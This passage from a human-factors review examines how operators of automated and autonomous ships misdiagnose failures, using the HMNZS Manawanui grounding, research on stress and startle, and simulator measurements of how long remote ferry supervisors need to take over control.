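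A more familiar breakdown is fixation, in which a person keeps their first frame despite contrary evidence. Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts from people who had got lost while driving. Lost drivers may "bend the map", explaining away each discrepancy between the road and the route they believe they are on. One misread landmark then leads to another. A navigator who mistakes one headland for the next can likewise go on misidentifying landmarks along a whole coast. Stress can make fixation worse by narrowing attention.

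When software is opaque, operators can explain away almost any mismatch by assuming that the software has detected something they cannot see. This knowledge shield is hard to disprove because the assumption is sometimes true. If the software also changes with use or through updates, operators can attribute strange behaviour to the latest version, and their experience of how the system behaved last month becomes a weaker reason to object.

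An operator can also keep a frame by blaming the mismatch on a sensor. This is often correct, which makes the habit hard to break. Suppose that over 1,000 crossings, a ferry's camera system reports 52 objects that the radar does not show, of which 50 are reflections and two are kayaks. An operator who always blames the camera will be right 96% of the time but will ignore both kayaks. The remedy is a quick check that does not rely on the suspect sensor, such as a look through a second camera. With machine learning, the rate of false reports may change with the light, the season or a software update, so an operator has to keep relearning how far to trust the system.

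When several alarms sound together, they may fit more than one frame. For example, an offshore vessel holding position might get a thruster alarm, a position alarm and a power alarm within half a minute. An electrical fault could have weakened the thruster and disturbed the position sensor, or a bad position reading could have made the thrusters work so hard that they overloaded the power supply. In the first case the crew should restore power, and in the second they should disconnect the sensor. Sieck and colleagues suggest that people search more efficiently if they keep competing frames in mind, because they can then look for a cue that tells the frames apart. Here that cue might be whether the voltage dropped before or after the thrusters began to work harder.

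An autonomous navigation system can hide such clues by merging radar, camera and satellite data before it plans a path. The operator may see only that the vessel has slowed and changed route. A dirty lens, a jammed satellite signal or a real obstacle could cause this.

Finally, members of a team can hold different frames without knowing it. Suppose a navigator and an engineer in an ROC both remark that a ship is slowing down. The navigator thinks it is giving way, and the engineer thinks the engine is overheating. They seem to agree, so neither explains further. Something similar happened aboard the US destroyer *John S. McCain* before its collision in 2017, when sailors lost track of which console controlled the steering.

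*A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* treats sense-making as spread across people and displays, so a team's understanding depends partly on what each display shows and who sees it. An AI system adds an interpretation that nobody says aloud. An operator may assume the software has recognised a fishing boat when it has classed the boat as a buoy. Unless a display shows the label, nobody will discover the mismatch until the vessel fails to give way.

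Agreement can also mislead a team, because several people who rely on the same evidence provide little more protection against error than one person does. The Watchkeeper crew broadly shared one explanation, but they had drawn it largely from the same video and radio reports.

### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

The Royal New Zealand Navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 while surveying the seabed. It sank the next day, but all 75 people on board survived. The ship was using a conventional autopilot, so the accident is evidence about ordinary automation, not AI. It is useful here because the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs the crew's words and the ship's movements almost second by second from the bridge recorder.

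At its stern, the ship had two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push in any direction. When the ship was "in hand", the officer of the watch pointed them with the bridge controls. When the autopilot was on, it pointed them to hold the heading. A supervisor was on the bridge with the officer.

| Time | On the bridge | What the ship was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11 | The officer turns the ship to a heading of 340°, towards land | In hand; both thrusters follow the controls |
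| 18:13 | The officer and supervisor discuss breakdown drills and readying the anchors | On autopilot, holding 340° |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard | The thrusters do not follow; the heading stays at 340° |
| 18:15 | The officer demands a sharper angle and more power, then reports no steering to starboard; nobody mentions an alarm from the electronic chart | Thruster power rises from 40% to about 75% |
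| 18:16 | The supervisor suggests the bow thruster; the officer orders the stern thrusters astern; the supervisor calls the captain | The ordered and actual thruster angles clearly differ |
| 18:17 | The officer calls for an emergency shutdown; the captain arrives | At full power, the thrusters still push ahead; the ship hits the reef at 18:17:59 |
| 18:18–18:20 | The officer shuts down the engines; the crew try the main and backup controls | The ship comes almost to a stop on the reef at 18:19:30 |
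| 18:27 | Someone asks about taking the ship out of autopilot | The crew regain control of the thrusters |

The autopilot was on and working, but the crew believed they had lost control of the thrusters. The court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering or control failure. The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first failed turn and the grounding.

Several cues contradicted their belief. Perhaps the plainest was the heading, which held steady at 340°, whereas a ship without thruster control in a wind of 20 to 25 knots would probably have wandered. Both thrusters had also stopped responding to commands at the same moment, which was more likely to have a shared cause, such as the control mode, than to be a coincidence. The thrusters' movements were another clue. On autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one made the corrections, and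 the court used this pattern to identify the mode from the recording.

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui misdiagnosed the problem. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the standard procedures for the failure they believed they had should still have prompted them to check whether the ship was under manual control. In the court's final report, the first step on the emergency cards is to switch from autopilot to hand control, and the second, if that fails, is to take all thrust off the affected thruster. Had the crew followed the card at once, they would have regained steering without realising that their diagnosis was wrong.

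Instead, the crew's actions made their diagnosis look more convincing. The officer's controls could still raise the power but could not turn the thrusters, so each attempt to turn or stop pushed the ship harder towards the reef. Its speed had risen from about 6 knots to 10.7 knots by the time it struck. To someone who believed he had ordered full astern, the acceleration looked like proof of a serious breakdown. Weick's point applies here with harmful results, because the crew's own actions produced the evidence that misled them.

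The captain arrived 39 seconds before the grounding. The officer told her that he had full astern on and that the ship was not stopping. He had set the controls to full astern, but the thrusters were still driving ahead, so he was reporting his interpretation along with what he had observed. She asked whether they had any steerage, then told him to turn instead of going astern, but the autopilot prevented that too. If he had said that the controls were astern, the ship was accelerating and the heading had not moved, she might have had more reason to ask about the mode.

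After the officer shut down the engines, the evidence became even less useful. The crew tried the main and backup controls and got no response, but the cause could have been either the stopped engines or a control failure. Someone took the ship out of autopilot nearly ten minutes after the grounding. The recorder then picked up a voice telling the captain, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

The conversation about breakdown drills came about 70 seconds before the first failed turn. It may have made a breakdown the first explanation to come to mind, though that is conjecture. The evidence on training is firmer. Neither the officer nor the supervisor had completed all the required thruster training, and neither the supervisor nor the captain held the Navy's endorsement for this particular ship. They therefore had less knowledge to help them find a better explanation.

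### Does the theory predict breakdowns?

The data/frame theory fits the *Manawanui* accident closely, but it would have fitted just as well if the officer had prevented the accident. He kept his explanation, which counts as preserving the frame under the theory. If he had switched off the autopilot at 18:16, that would have counted as reframing. The theory could not have predicted the accident because it does not specify beforehand which cue would make this officer change his mind. Sieck and colleagues report that their six activities cover all the sense-making they observed, but they also acknowledge that they need to define more precisely how each activity works.

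The theory does support some broader predictions, such as that experts and novices reason in much the same way but experts have more knowledge to reason with. Sieck and colleagues gave six expert and six novice military information officers a series of reports from peacekeeping operations, one at a time. Both groups used the same strategies to connect the reports, but the experts found more connections, and the novices were more likely to dismiss important reports as noise.

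A second prediction is that people are more likely to abandon a wrong frame if they try to explain the evidence that does not fit it. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, people started from a false hypothesis and tried to discover how certain genes control others. None of those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis found the answer, but those who set out to explain the results that did not fit usually did.

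Sieck and colleagues then looked for the same habit in a military problem. Students in Kosovo had almost stopped using a bus after the US Army reduced its escort. Half of the experts and 23% of the other participants with field experience asked why, compared with 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained novices. But only three participants considered the correct explanation, that the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, and those with field experience were no more likely to consider it.

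The evidence that experts fixate less is also mixed. In another problem, participants with field experience considered more explanations than trained novices did. But across the studies, confidence tended to rise with experience, even though the problems were ambiguous. An experienced captain may therefore consider more explanations than a novice would and still be overconfident in the conclusion.

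Some evidence from aviation suggests that recognition depends on expectations. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which pilots dealt quickly with emergencies presented as they were in training, but failed to recognise similar ones in a different context. In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) trained pilots to handle opaque and ambiguous situations. Afterwards the pilots did more to prepare for what might happen next. Better performance was associated with several of the behaviours the researchers had expected, including spending more time managing uncertainty, but these associations were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

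A ship simulator could test more rigorously whether officers anchor on the first cue they see. Two groups would face the same hidden mode error and receive the same cues, but one group would first see a cue that suggests a broken thruster and the other a cue that suggests the wrong mode. If first cues act as anchors, the thruster group should check the mode later and run aground more often. If the order made no difference, that would be evidence against the theory.

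### Hindsight and "loss of situation awareness"

Anyone who reads the *Manawanui* timeline already knows that the ship was on autopilot, so the mistake looks obvious. This is hindsight bias. The right-hand column of the table sets out mode, power and thruster response together, using the findings of an inquiry that interviewed 64 witnesses in 101 interviews. The crew had to work this out themselves, at dusk, while trying to stop the ship. An investigator can pick out the few cues that mattered, but the crew had to find them among many others without knowing which were important.

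Hindsight bias does not excuse every error. It is fairer to judge the crew against the emergency card than to ask why they failed to recognise what the investigators later worked out, because the card was written before the accident and its first step did not require knowing the cause.

Accident reports often explain such events as a "loss of situation awareness". The official Watchkeeper report listed it as a causal factor. Rankin and colleagues object that the phrase suggests inattention and leaves out how context and expectations guide where people look. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence that a crew lost awareness is that they crashed. Lynch and colleagues, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, treat human error as the starting point of an investigation, which then has to show why the decision made sense at the time.

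The disagreement reflects two views of how people work with automation. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) contrasts a model that measures an individual's thinking against a norm with one that focuses on sense-making, and notes that they lead to different remedies. A strength of the first view is that researchers can measure situation awareness before anything goes wrong. Müller-Plath and colleagues did so by freezing their simulator and questioning the students. A low score obtained this way is evidence in its own right, unlike a label applied after an accident.

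The *Manawanui* inquiry falls between these positions. It named "a loss of awareness" as a direct cause, but specified that the crew were unaware the ship was in autopilot, which the voice recording independently confirms. The court also chose not to look for a single root cause. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and inadequate procedures. In it, the chief of the Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, describes a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". For example, the court found that the officer on the bridge was not eligible for the endorsement he held, and although the ship had a card that put the mode check first, nobody followed it until the ship was on the reef.

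## What stress and time pressure do to attention and decisions

Operators often have to diagnose a failure while alarmed, short of time or both. Stress and time pressure can make a wrong diagnosis harder to give up and push the operator to act before finding a better one. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots and laboratory volunteers, so it is a better guide to how pressure impairs decisions than to how much it would impair them at sea.

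### Startle, surprise, stress and time pressure

Accident reports often fail to distinguish between startle, surprise, stress and time pressure, which have different causes. Startle is a reflex that follows something sudden, intense or threatening. The body starts to react within 10 to 20 milliseconds, with a blink, tense muscles in the face and neck, and a pause in what the person was doing. Surprise is a slower response to something that does not fit the person's expectations and that they cannot immediately explain. Stress arises when a person judges that a situation demands more than they can manage and threatens their well-being. Time pressure comes from having too little time, or believing so.

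Suppose an operator in an ROC is watching a ferry cross a harbour. A collision alarm startles the operator, who flinches. The ferry is turning towards the quay when it should be going straight ahead, which surprises the operator. The operator feels stress because they do not know how to stop the turn and fear for the passengers. They are also under time pressure because the ferry will hit the quay in 90 seconds.

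Stress, time pressure, startle and surprise can each occur without the others. Landman (2019), a doctoral thesis on how airline pilots deal with unexpected events, gives the example of lightning striking an aircraft in a thunderstorm, which startles pilots even though they knew it might happen. A harbour pilot who has berthed ships in strong tides hundreds of times may feel no stress, despite having little time for each order. A silent failure at sea will probably surprise the operator without startling them, because there is no noise.

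Surprise also seems to be a more common problem than startle in aviation. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023) cites a count of 902 incident reports of surprise and 134 of startle in a US aviation safety database from 1994 to 2013. Only 37% of the startle reports involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise. These counts are only a rough guide because they depend on what people chose to report and which word they used.

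### How startle and surprise delay a new explanation

Landman and colleagues published a model of this process in 2017. It combines the perceptual cycle and the data/frame theory, which the previous section described, with research on startle and stress. Applied to the ferry, it has four steps:

1. The operator makes a fast, almost automatic judgement that the alarm means danger. They flinch, look for its source and become stressed.
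2. They see that the ferry is turning when they expected it to go straight. A mismatch this obvious causes surprise, but a fainter one might pass unnoticed, because people easily miss weak cues that they consider unlikely.
3. They begin a slower, deliberate appraisal to decide whether to keep, extend or replace their frame. People tend to avoid replacing it completely, perhaps to save effort.
4. Stress interferes with this slower appraisal. It draws attention to whatever seems threatening and away from the cues that would test the explanation. The longer the operator goes without an answer, the more stressed they may become.

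Surprise therefore delays the operator, who must find a new explanation. Stress, which startle can set off, adds to the delay by leaving the operator less able to find one.

A crew can also fail to find the right explanation without being startled. In 2005 the captain of West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 apparently mistook an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift, for an engine failure. He disregarded two calls of "stall" from the first officer and the aircraft's warnings. Landman notes that the crew seemed to underestimate the danger, because they asked air traffic control for a lower altitude instead of declaring an emergency.

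One of the thesis's experiments tested the model on 20 airline pilots. Each pilot handled two simulated stalls, one expected and one unexpected. The pilots had just had refresher training, but the proportion who followed the recovery procedure fell by around 25% when the stall was unexpected. Their heart rates did not differ significantly between the two stalls, which suggests that they did worse because they had to work out what was happening, not because they were more physically aroused. With only 20 pilots, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference in heart rate.

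A newer experiment seems to point the other way. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short simulated flights alone. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Their click speed indicated how much mental capacity they had to spare. The more startled the pilots said they were, the slower they clicked, by 49 milliseconds for each point on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect on click speed.

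Startle had a small effect. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters on a ship that takes minutes to stop. Workload affected the pilots more. When an engine failed and they had to correct the aircraft by hand, they clicked 257 milliseconds more slowly than during a normal take-off, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower. The slowing soon faded after a lightning strike or the loss of a display, neither of which required them to intervene.

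The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. In the first, pilots had to recognise the stall and choose the right procedure. In the second, Chen and colleagues measured spare capacity for 28 seconds after each event. They suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to require much reframing. Neither experiment measured how long people take to explain a puzzling fault, which is probably what matters most on a bridge.

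### Attention, memory and habit

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues when they are emotionally aroused, and that they first drop the cues least central to the task. This helps when the dropped cues are irrelevant, but it does harm when an operator watches only the gap between the ferry and the quay and misses the small mode indicator that would explain why the ferry is turning.

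There is fairly strong evidence that stress narrows attention. In a 1971 study, Gershon Weltman and colleagues put novices in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never rose. The novices' hearts beat faster than those of a control group. They did just as well as the control group on a visual task in front of them but missed more lights at the edge of their vision. It is harder to predict which cues a person under stress will miss, because a cue can be central by being in front of them, by mattering to their goal or by looking dangerous.

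Stress also affects working memory, which an operator uses to keep the distance to the quay in mind while reading a list of alarms. Landman cites research in which anxious people were worse at switching between tasks and ignoring irrelevant information. In 2016 Grant Shields and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that acute stress impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and mental flexibility by about 0.3. These average effects are small, but the experiments mostly used mild stressors, such as giving a speech or holding a hand in icy water.

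People under stress also prefer familiar and simple responses. In the stall experiment, all 20 pilots immediately tried to level the wings, against the procedure, even when they expected the stall, so habit explains this better than surprise does. A habit is useful when it suits the failure. Aboard the *Manawanui*, the officer tried to stop the ship by ordering full astern, which would have been sensible if the thrusters had been following the controls.

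Groups may become rigid too. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a threatened group considers less information, falls back on routine and leaves decisions to fewer people, a pattern they called threat rigidity. On a bridge, a captain might start giving every order while a junior officer who has noticed the wrong mode says nothing. This can save time if the captain understands the problem, but otherwise the crew loses a chance to correct the mistake.

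The evidence for threat rigidity is weaker than the evidence for narrowed attention. Staw and colleagues built their theory from earlier research instead of testing it directly. In a 1991 experiment with US Navy personnel, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that people under stress, including those in charge, became more, not less, receptive to information from their partners.

Textbooks often summarise the effects of stress with the Yerkes–Dodson curve, an upside-down U in which performance peaks at moderate arousal. The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong box and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn the right one. Stronger shocks sped up learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when the boxes were harder to tell apart. The groups of mice were very small, and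 the experiment measured neither arousal nor performance in general. Later writers substituted those terms for shock strength and learning speed.

The curve is also hard to disprove, because it does not specify where the peak lies for a given person and task. If an operator does badly, someone can always say the operator was past the peak or had not reached it. Having too little to do can harm an operator's attention, but the curve does not justify putting operators under pressure to keep them alert.

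### Why experts lose their advantage

Experts can often decide well in very little time. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders rarely compared options. In about four out of five decisions, they recognised the type of situation, thought of one action that should work and took it, sometimes after imagining how it would turn out. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions. A ship's officer makes one when they see a crossing vessel's lights and alter course without comparing alternatives.

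Recognition depends on familiar patterns. Landman gives the example of expert chess players, who can take in and reproduce a position quickly, but only if it makes sense in the game. In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Both conditions hold for an officer who has handled a ship in strong winds for years.

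When a misread reflection makes a ferry swerve in empty water, as in the previous section's example, the officer has no familiar pattern to recognise. Unless they later learn the cause, they also get no useful feedback from the experience. Other new kinds of software failure may present the same problems. MacKinnon, Man and colleagues (2015), in *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, warned that a highly stressed operator may be unable to troubleshoot a sudden failure of an opaque system in time. They did not measure this, but it fits research on expertise. Zhang and colleagues add that a mismatch between the operator's picture of the situation and the system's can also increase stress and impair decisions.

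Recognition can also produce a wrong answer quickly. In 2013 a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane began to climb because the crew had unintentionally selected an autopilot mode. They noticed and disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later started to roll left, they assumed the autopilot was responsible again, but it was off. The roll came from a rudder deflection that the autopilot had been compensating for. The crew took 80 seconds to realise this. Landman suggests that the earlier event had made the autopilot the easiest explanation to recall.

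Findings on whether experience helps are mixed. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the responses of pilots with more flight hours tended to slow less (a correlation of about −0.6). But Landman reviews studies in which expertise made no difference in unfamiliar situations or slightly worsened performance. Experience may make routine handling easier, which leaves more attention for the problem, but it may not help an operator explain a fault they have never seen.

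### Trading accuracy for speed

Even a calm person makes more mistakes when they decide faster. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes this for choices between two answers. The person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence moves towards the correct answer, and s is the amount of noise. The formulas are

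accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

A person under time pressure lowers the threshold and so decides with less evidence. Poor evidence, for example from an unclear display, lowers the drift instead. The table shows both effects with s = 1.

| Situation | v | a | Accuracy | Mean time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, careful choice | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
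| Good evidence, hurried choice | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Poor evidence, same threshold as the careful choice | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Poor evidence, higher threshold | 0.25 | 4 | 88% | 12.19 |

Hurrying cuts the person's decision time by about 70% but more than doubles their mistakes. That can be worthwhile if a mistake is easy to reverse, such as slowing down unnecessarily in open water. Poor evidence is harder to make up for, because if the drift (the average rate at which evidence builds toward the correct choice) halves, the person needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy.

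Spending longer on the same evidence does not help an operator who is misreading it. If the evidence consistently seems to favour the wrong answer, so that v is −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a wrong choice from 73% to 88%. An operator with the wrong frame benefits from extra time only if they use it to look for different evidence.

Ratcliff developed the model for quick, simple choices, such as whether a word had appeared in a list. A diagnosis at sea has many possible answers, the operator chooses where to look, and the evidence changes as the ship moves. The model can therefore illustrate the trade-off but cannot predict how many seconds an operator needs. The next section covers measured takeover times, including an experiment that gave ferry operators either 20 or 60 seconds.

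### What researchers have measured in mariners

In several simulator studies, researchers have looked for signs of stress in mariners' brains, hearts and eyes. For *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* (2023), Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues recreated a 2008 collision in the Dover Strait. Thirteen mariners kept watch alone, and another 13 had a lookout who reported nearby ships. The researchers calculated indexes of stress, workload and attention from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

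Mariners working alone had higher stress and workload and lower attention than those with a lookout, although the two groups' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly. Those with a lookout reacted 22.5% faster, and the researchers report that the probability of a collision was 61.5% lower. The lookout also gave the mariners information, so their faster reactions may have had little to do with lower stress. The researchers do not give a standardised effect size for stress, but their p-value of 0.008 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between working alone and the stress index. That is a large effect, though large effects in small samples often shrink in repeat studies.

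Heart rate evidence from mariners is less clear. In *Data-Driven Simulation of Navigator Stress in Close-Quarter Ship Encounters* (2025), 24 Indonesian seafarers took a simulated ship through dangerous encounters modelled on real traffic near the port of Makassar. The study measured their heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. In one part of the exercise, an index of this variability correlated with self-rated stress at 0.43. But the seafarers gave those ratings before the exercise began, so the result does not show that the encounters caused the stress. The study also compared several measures across six parts of the exercise without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. It found no consistent link between heart rate variability and workload.

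Researchers have studied remote operators even less. Kari, Gausdal and Steinert (2022), in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, tested three people with no experience of the job. The participants monitored three ships in good visibility in the easier scenario, and five ships at night in strong wind, with two risks of an accident, in the harder one. The researchers concluded that bad weather and extra ships raised stress but the risk of an accident did not. But all these conditions changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two of the printed p-values are also about ten times too large for the test results beside them.

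The timing of a measurement also matters. In *Evaluating Emotional Response and Effort in Nautical Simulation Training Using Noninvasive Methods*, Žagar (2025) recorded the heart rates of 15 students before and after collision-avoidance exercises. The average rose only from 74.8 to 76.2 beats per minute, but these readings would have missed any peak during the exercises. By contrast, in *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (2026), 72 US Air Force clinicians wore chest sensors throughout simulated medical flights. Their heart rate variability differed from its resting level by 0.54 to 1.22 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Movement rather than stress may have caused some of this difference.

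*AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025) describes three studies of stress, attention or mental load. The most relevant to a failing control system is a 2024 study by Xue and colleagues, in which stress from equipment failures or poor visibility impaired performance in training. A 2019 study used eye tracking to compare where novice and expert officers looked, and a 2020 study measured pupil size, among other signals, to assess mental load during simulated navigation.

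A simulator cannot fully reproduce the stress of real danger. Landman points out that participants expect something to happen and that researchers cannot ethically make them believe they are unsafe. Researchers partly compensate by adding distractions, simultaneous failures and tight time limits, which make the task harder but not dangerous. Chen and colleagues also think their pilots were less startled than they would have been in a real emergency. Simulators are therefore probably better for learning what kinds of mistakes people make than how often they would make them with passengers on board.

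Measurements on real ships have not yet filled this gap. *Heart rate variability as a strain parameter in maritime settings* (Vasylenko, Scheit and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 studies that had measured heart rate variability on board, with a median of 24 participants. Three of the 11 used the same group of 323 seafarers. The studies most often examined sailing schedules and the organisation of work and rest, so they provide more evidence about the strain of ordinary work at sea than about how people respond when a control system fails.

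## How much time a takeover needs

A calm operator with the right explanation can still fail if the takeover takes longer than the situation allows. Designers need to know how long people take to assume control so they can decide how early a system must warn the operator. Researchers have timed people in simulators and asked captains about emergencies they remember.

### Adding up the steps

A takeover has five parts, and it is safe only if they fit into the available time:

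detection + orientation + decision + mode change + vessel response ≤ available time

The first four parts cover the operator's steps described earlier: noticing the problem, understanding the situation, deciding what to do and taking control. The vessel's response is the time it takes to turn or slow down enough after the command.

The available time in this sum ends at the collision. A designer who instead ends it at the last moment when a command could still prevent the collision has to leave out the vessel's response time to avoid counting it twice.

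Suppose an autonomous ferry is making 10 knots when its software starts steering it towards a moored barge 600 metres away. The ferry will hit the barge in about 117 seconds. The table shows how the operator might spend those seconds, using invented times.

| Step | With an immediate alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Orientation | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
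| Decision | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Mode change | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Ferry's response | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Total | 95 seconds | 130 seconds |

With the alarm, the operator has 22 seconds to spare. Without it, the ferry hits the barge 13 seconds before it would have turned clear. The alarm shortens only detection, but everything else still takes 90 seconds. An alarm that sounded 30 seconds after the ferry began to turn would come too late.

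If the operator slows the ferry before finding the cause, some of these steps can overlap. Slowing down also gives the operator more time, because a ferry at half speed takes twice as long to cover the remaining distance.

### Setting a response deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, turned this condition into a design rule. They define two times for each operating situation. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the vessel safe without help. Automation may be in charge without continuous human attention only if

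T_DL > T_MR

Suggested rough values for T_MR are one minute for crew who are awake but busy with something else, and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, so the designer must also leave time for the vessel to respond.

Twenty minutes is a demanding requirement because two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close eight nautical miles in that time. The software would have to recognise the danger from even farther away to wake the crew and leave room for a turn. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. In a busy strait, the crew could have only seconds to take over, so someone would have to stay at the controls.

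The rule works only if the software can calculate its own deadline. Rødseth and Wennersberg illustrate this with an ordinary autopilot. An officer who knows the sea ahead is clear can leave the autopilot alone for a while, but has to keep watching near obstacles. If the autopilot is connected to an anti-collision radar that gives enough notice of any danger, the officer can do other work even near obstacles, although the autopilot steers the same way as before.

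Designers should have the automation hand over control before conditions reach the limit of what it can handle, because at that limit the operator would have to act at once. Rødseth and Wennersberg propose this arrangement and call it "constrained autonomy". Suppose a ferry's software can handle six nearby vessels, and harbour traffic can grow from five to seven within a minute. If the operator needs a minute to get ready, the software should request the handover at five. A handover like this happens inside the operational envelope and is part of normal operation.

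A deadline calculated this way protects the operator only from problems the software can predict. Fog and traffic are often predictable because they build up gradually, but Rødseth and colleagues point out that software cannot predict what a person steering another ship will do. A silent failure is worse. If the sensors have missed a kayak, the software may calculate a deadline of five minutes when the real one is 20 seconds, and the operator may trust that deadline and leave the controls.

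Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in an ROC very likely needs less than a minute after an alert to take over safely. They base this partly on an experiment in which seven seconds seemed to be enough for car drivers, although they acknowledge that understanding a ship's situation is a different process. They also assume that each operator is responsible for at most six ships and can pass difficult cases to colleagues. Their figure is an expert judgement, and a Norwegian simulator experiment offers more direct evidence.

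### The Norwegian ferry experiment

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested 32 people as remote supervisors of autonomous ferries (*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 2024). The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues used data from the experiment to study collisions (*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, 2024).

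Half of the participants were licensed navigators on ferries along the Norwegian coast, and the other half regularly played video games. The researchers also varied four conditions. Participants watched the automation for either 5 or 30 minutes before the critical event. They supervised either one ferry in light traffic, with fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries among 15 boats. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to take over, with or without a warning from the system asking them to do so.

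In the collision scenario, the ferry crossed the canal at 3 knots until another boat came within 40 metres. The ferry detected this boat and gradually stopped to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The automation could deal with only one boat at a time. To avoid a collision, the operator had to press a button for manual control and move the ferry with a joystick. The researchers set the available time by changing how far away the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat travels about 51 metres in 20 seconds and about 154 metres in 60 seconds.

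Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if the operator took control before the collision. The table shows the share of timely takeovers.

| Available time | Warning | One ferry, light traffic | Three ferries, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Yes or no | 100% | 100% |

Takeover time varied significantly with the available time (p < 0.0001), the warning (p = 0.0072) and the complexity of the task (p = 0.0353). It did not vary significantly with the length of monitoring (p = 0.16) or between navigators and gamers (p = 0.99).

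Most participants took over in time when the only difficulty was a short window or the lack of a warning, but nobody did with three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning. Participants with one ferry could keep its main view open throughout, while those with three had to check the surroundings of each, work out which was in danger and switch to its view before taking control. They therefore took longer to get oriented, and without a warning they also had to notice the problem themselves.

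Taking over in time did not guarantee a good takeover. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate if both boats were more than about 15 metres away at that moment, which is the combined length of the ferry and a boat. In their model, the probability of a timely and adequate takeover was 0.69 with 60 seconds available and 0.20 with 20 seconds. The standard was lenient, since a boat at 5 knots covers 15 metres in about six seconds, and the ferry might still have to start moving from a standstill.

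Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control. In three more, the operator pressed the takeover button in time but could not prevent a collision.

Monitoring for 30 minutes made participants more bored, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance. Among the participants who took over within the 20-second window, those who had monitored for 30 minutes even did better, with half of them then keeping a good distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for five minutes. These groups were so small that the difference may well be chance. Half an hour is also much shorter than a working shift, so the experiment provides little evidence about the loss of vigilance over several hours.

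### From a simulator to an error probability

Engineers assessing the safety of a whole ferry service need a failure probability for the operator as well as for the thrusters and sensors. They can get one from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task and identifying why. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) traces the first formal method to 1963 and notes that most methods come from the nuclear industry.

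The methods assume that people's performance depends on their working conditions, such as the time they have, their training and the quality of their displays, which analysts call performance shaping factors. Some methods multiply a basic error rate by a number for each factor. Another uses the time an action requires divided by the time available, which expresses the safety condition at the start of this section as a ratio.

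These methods need data, and autonomous ships have almost no accident record. Earlier studies of their operators relied mainly on expert judgement. Cheng and colleagues used the ferry experiment instead, in three stages:

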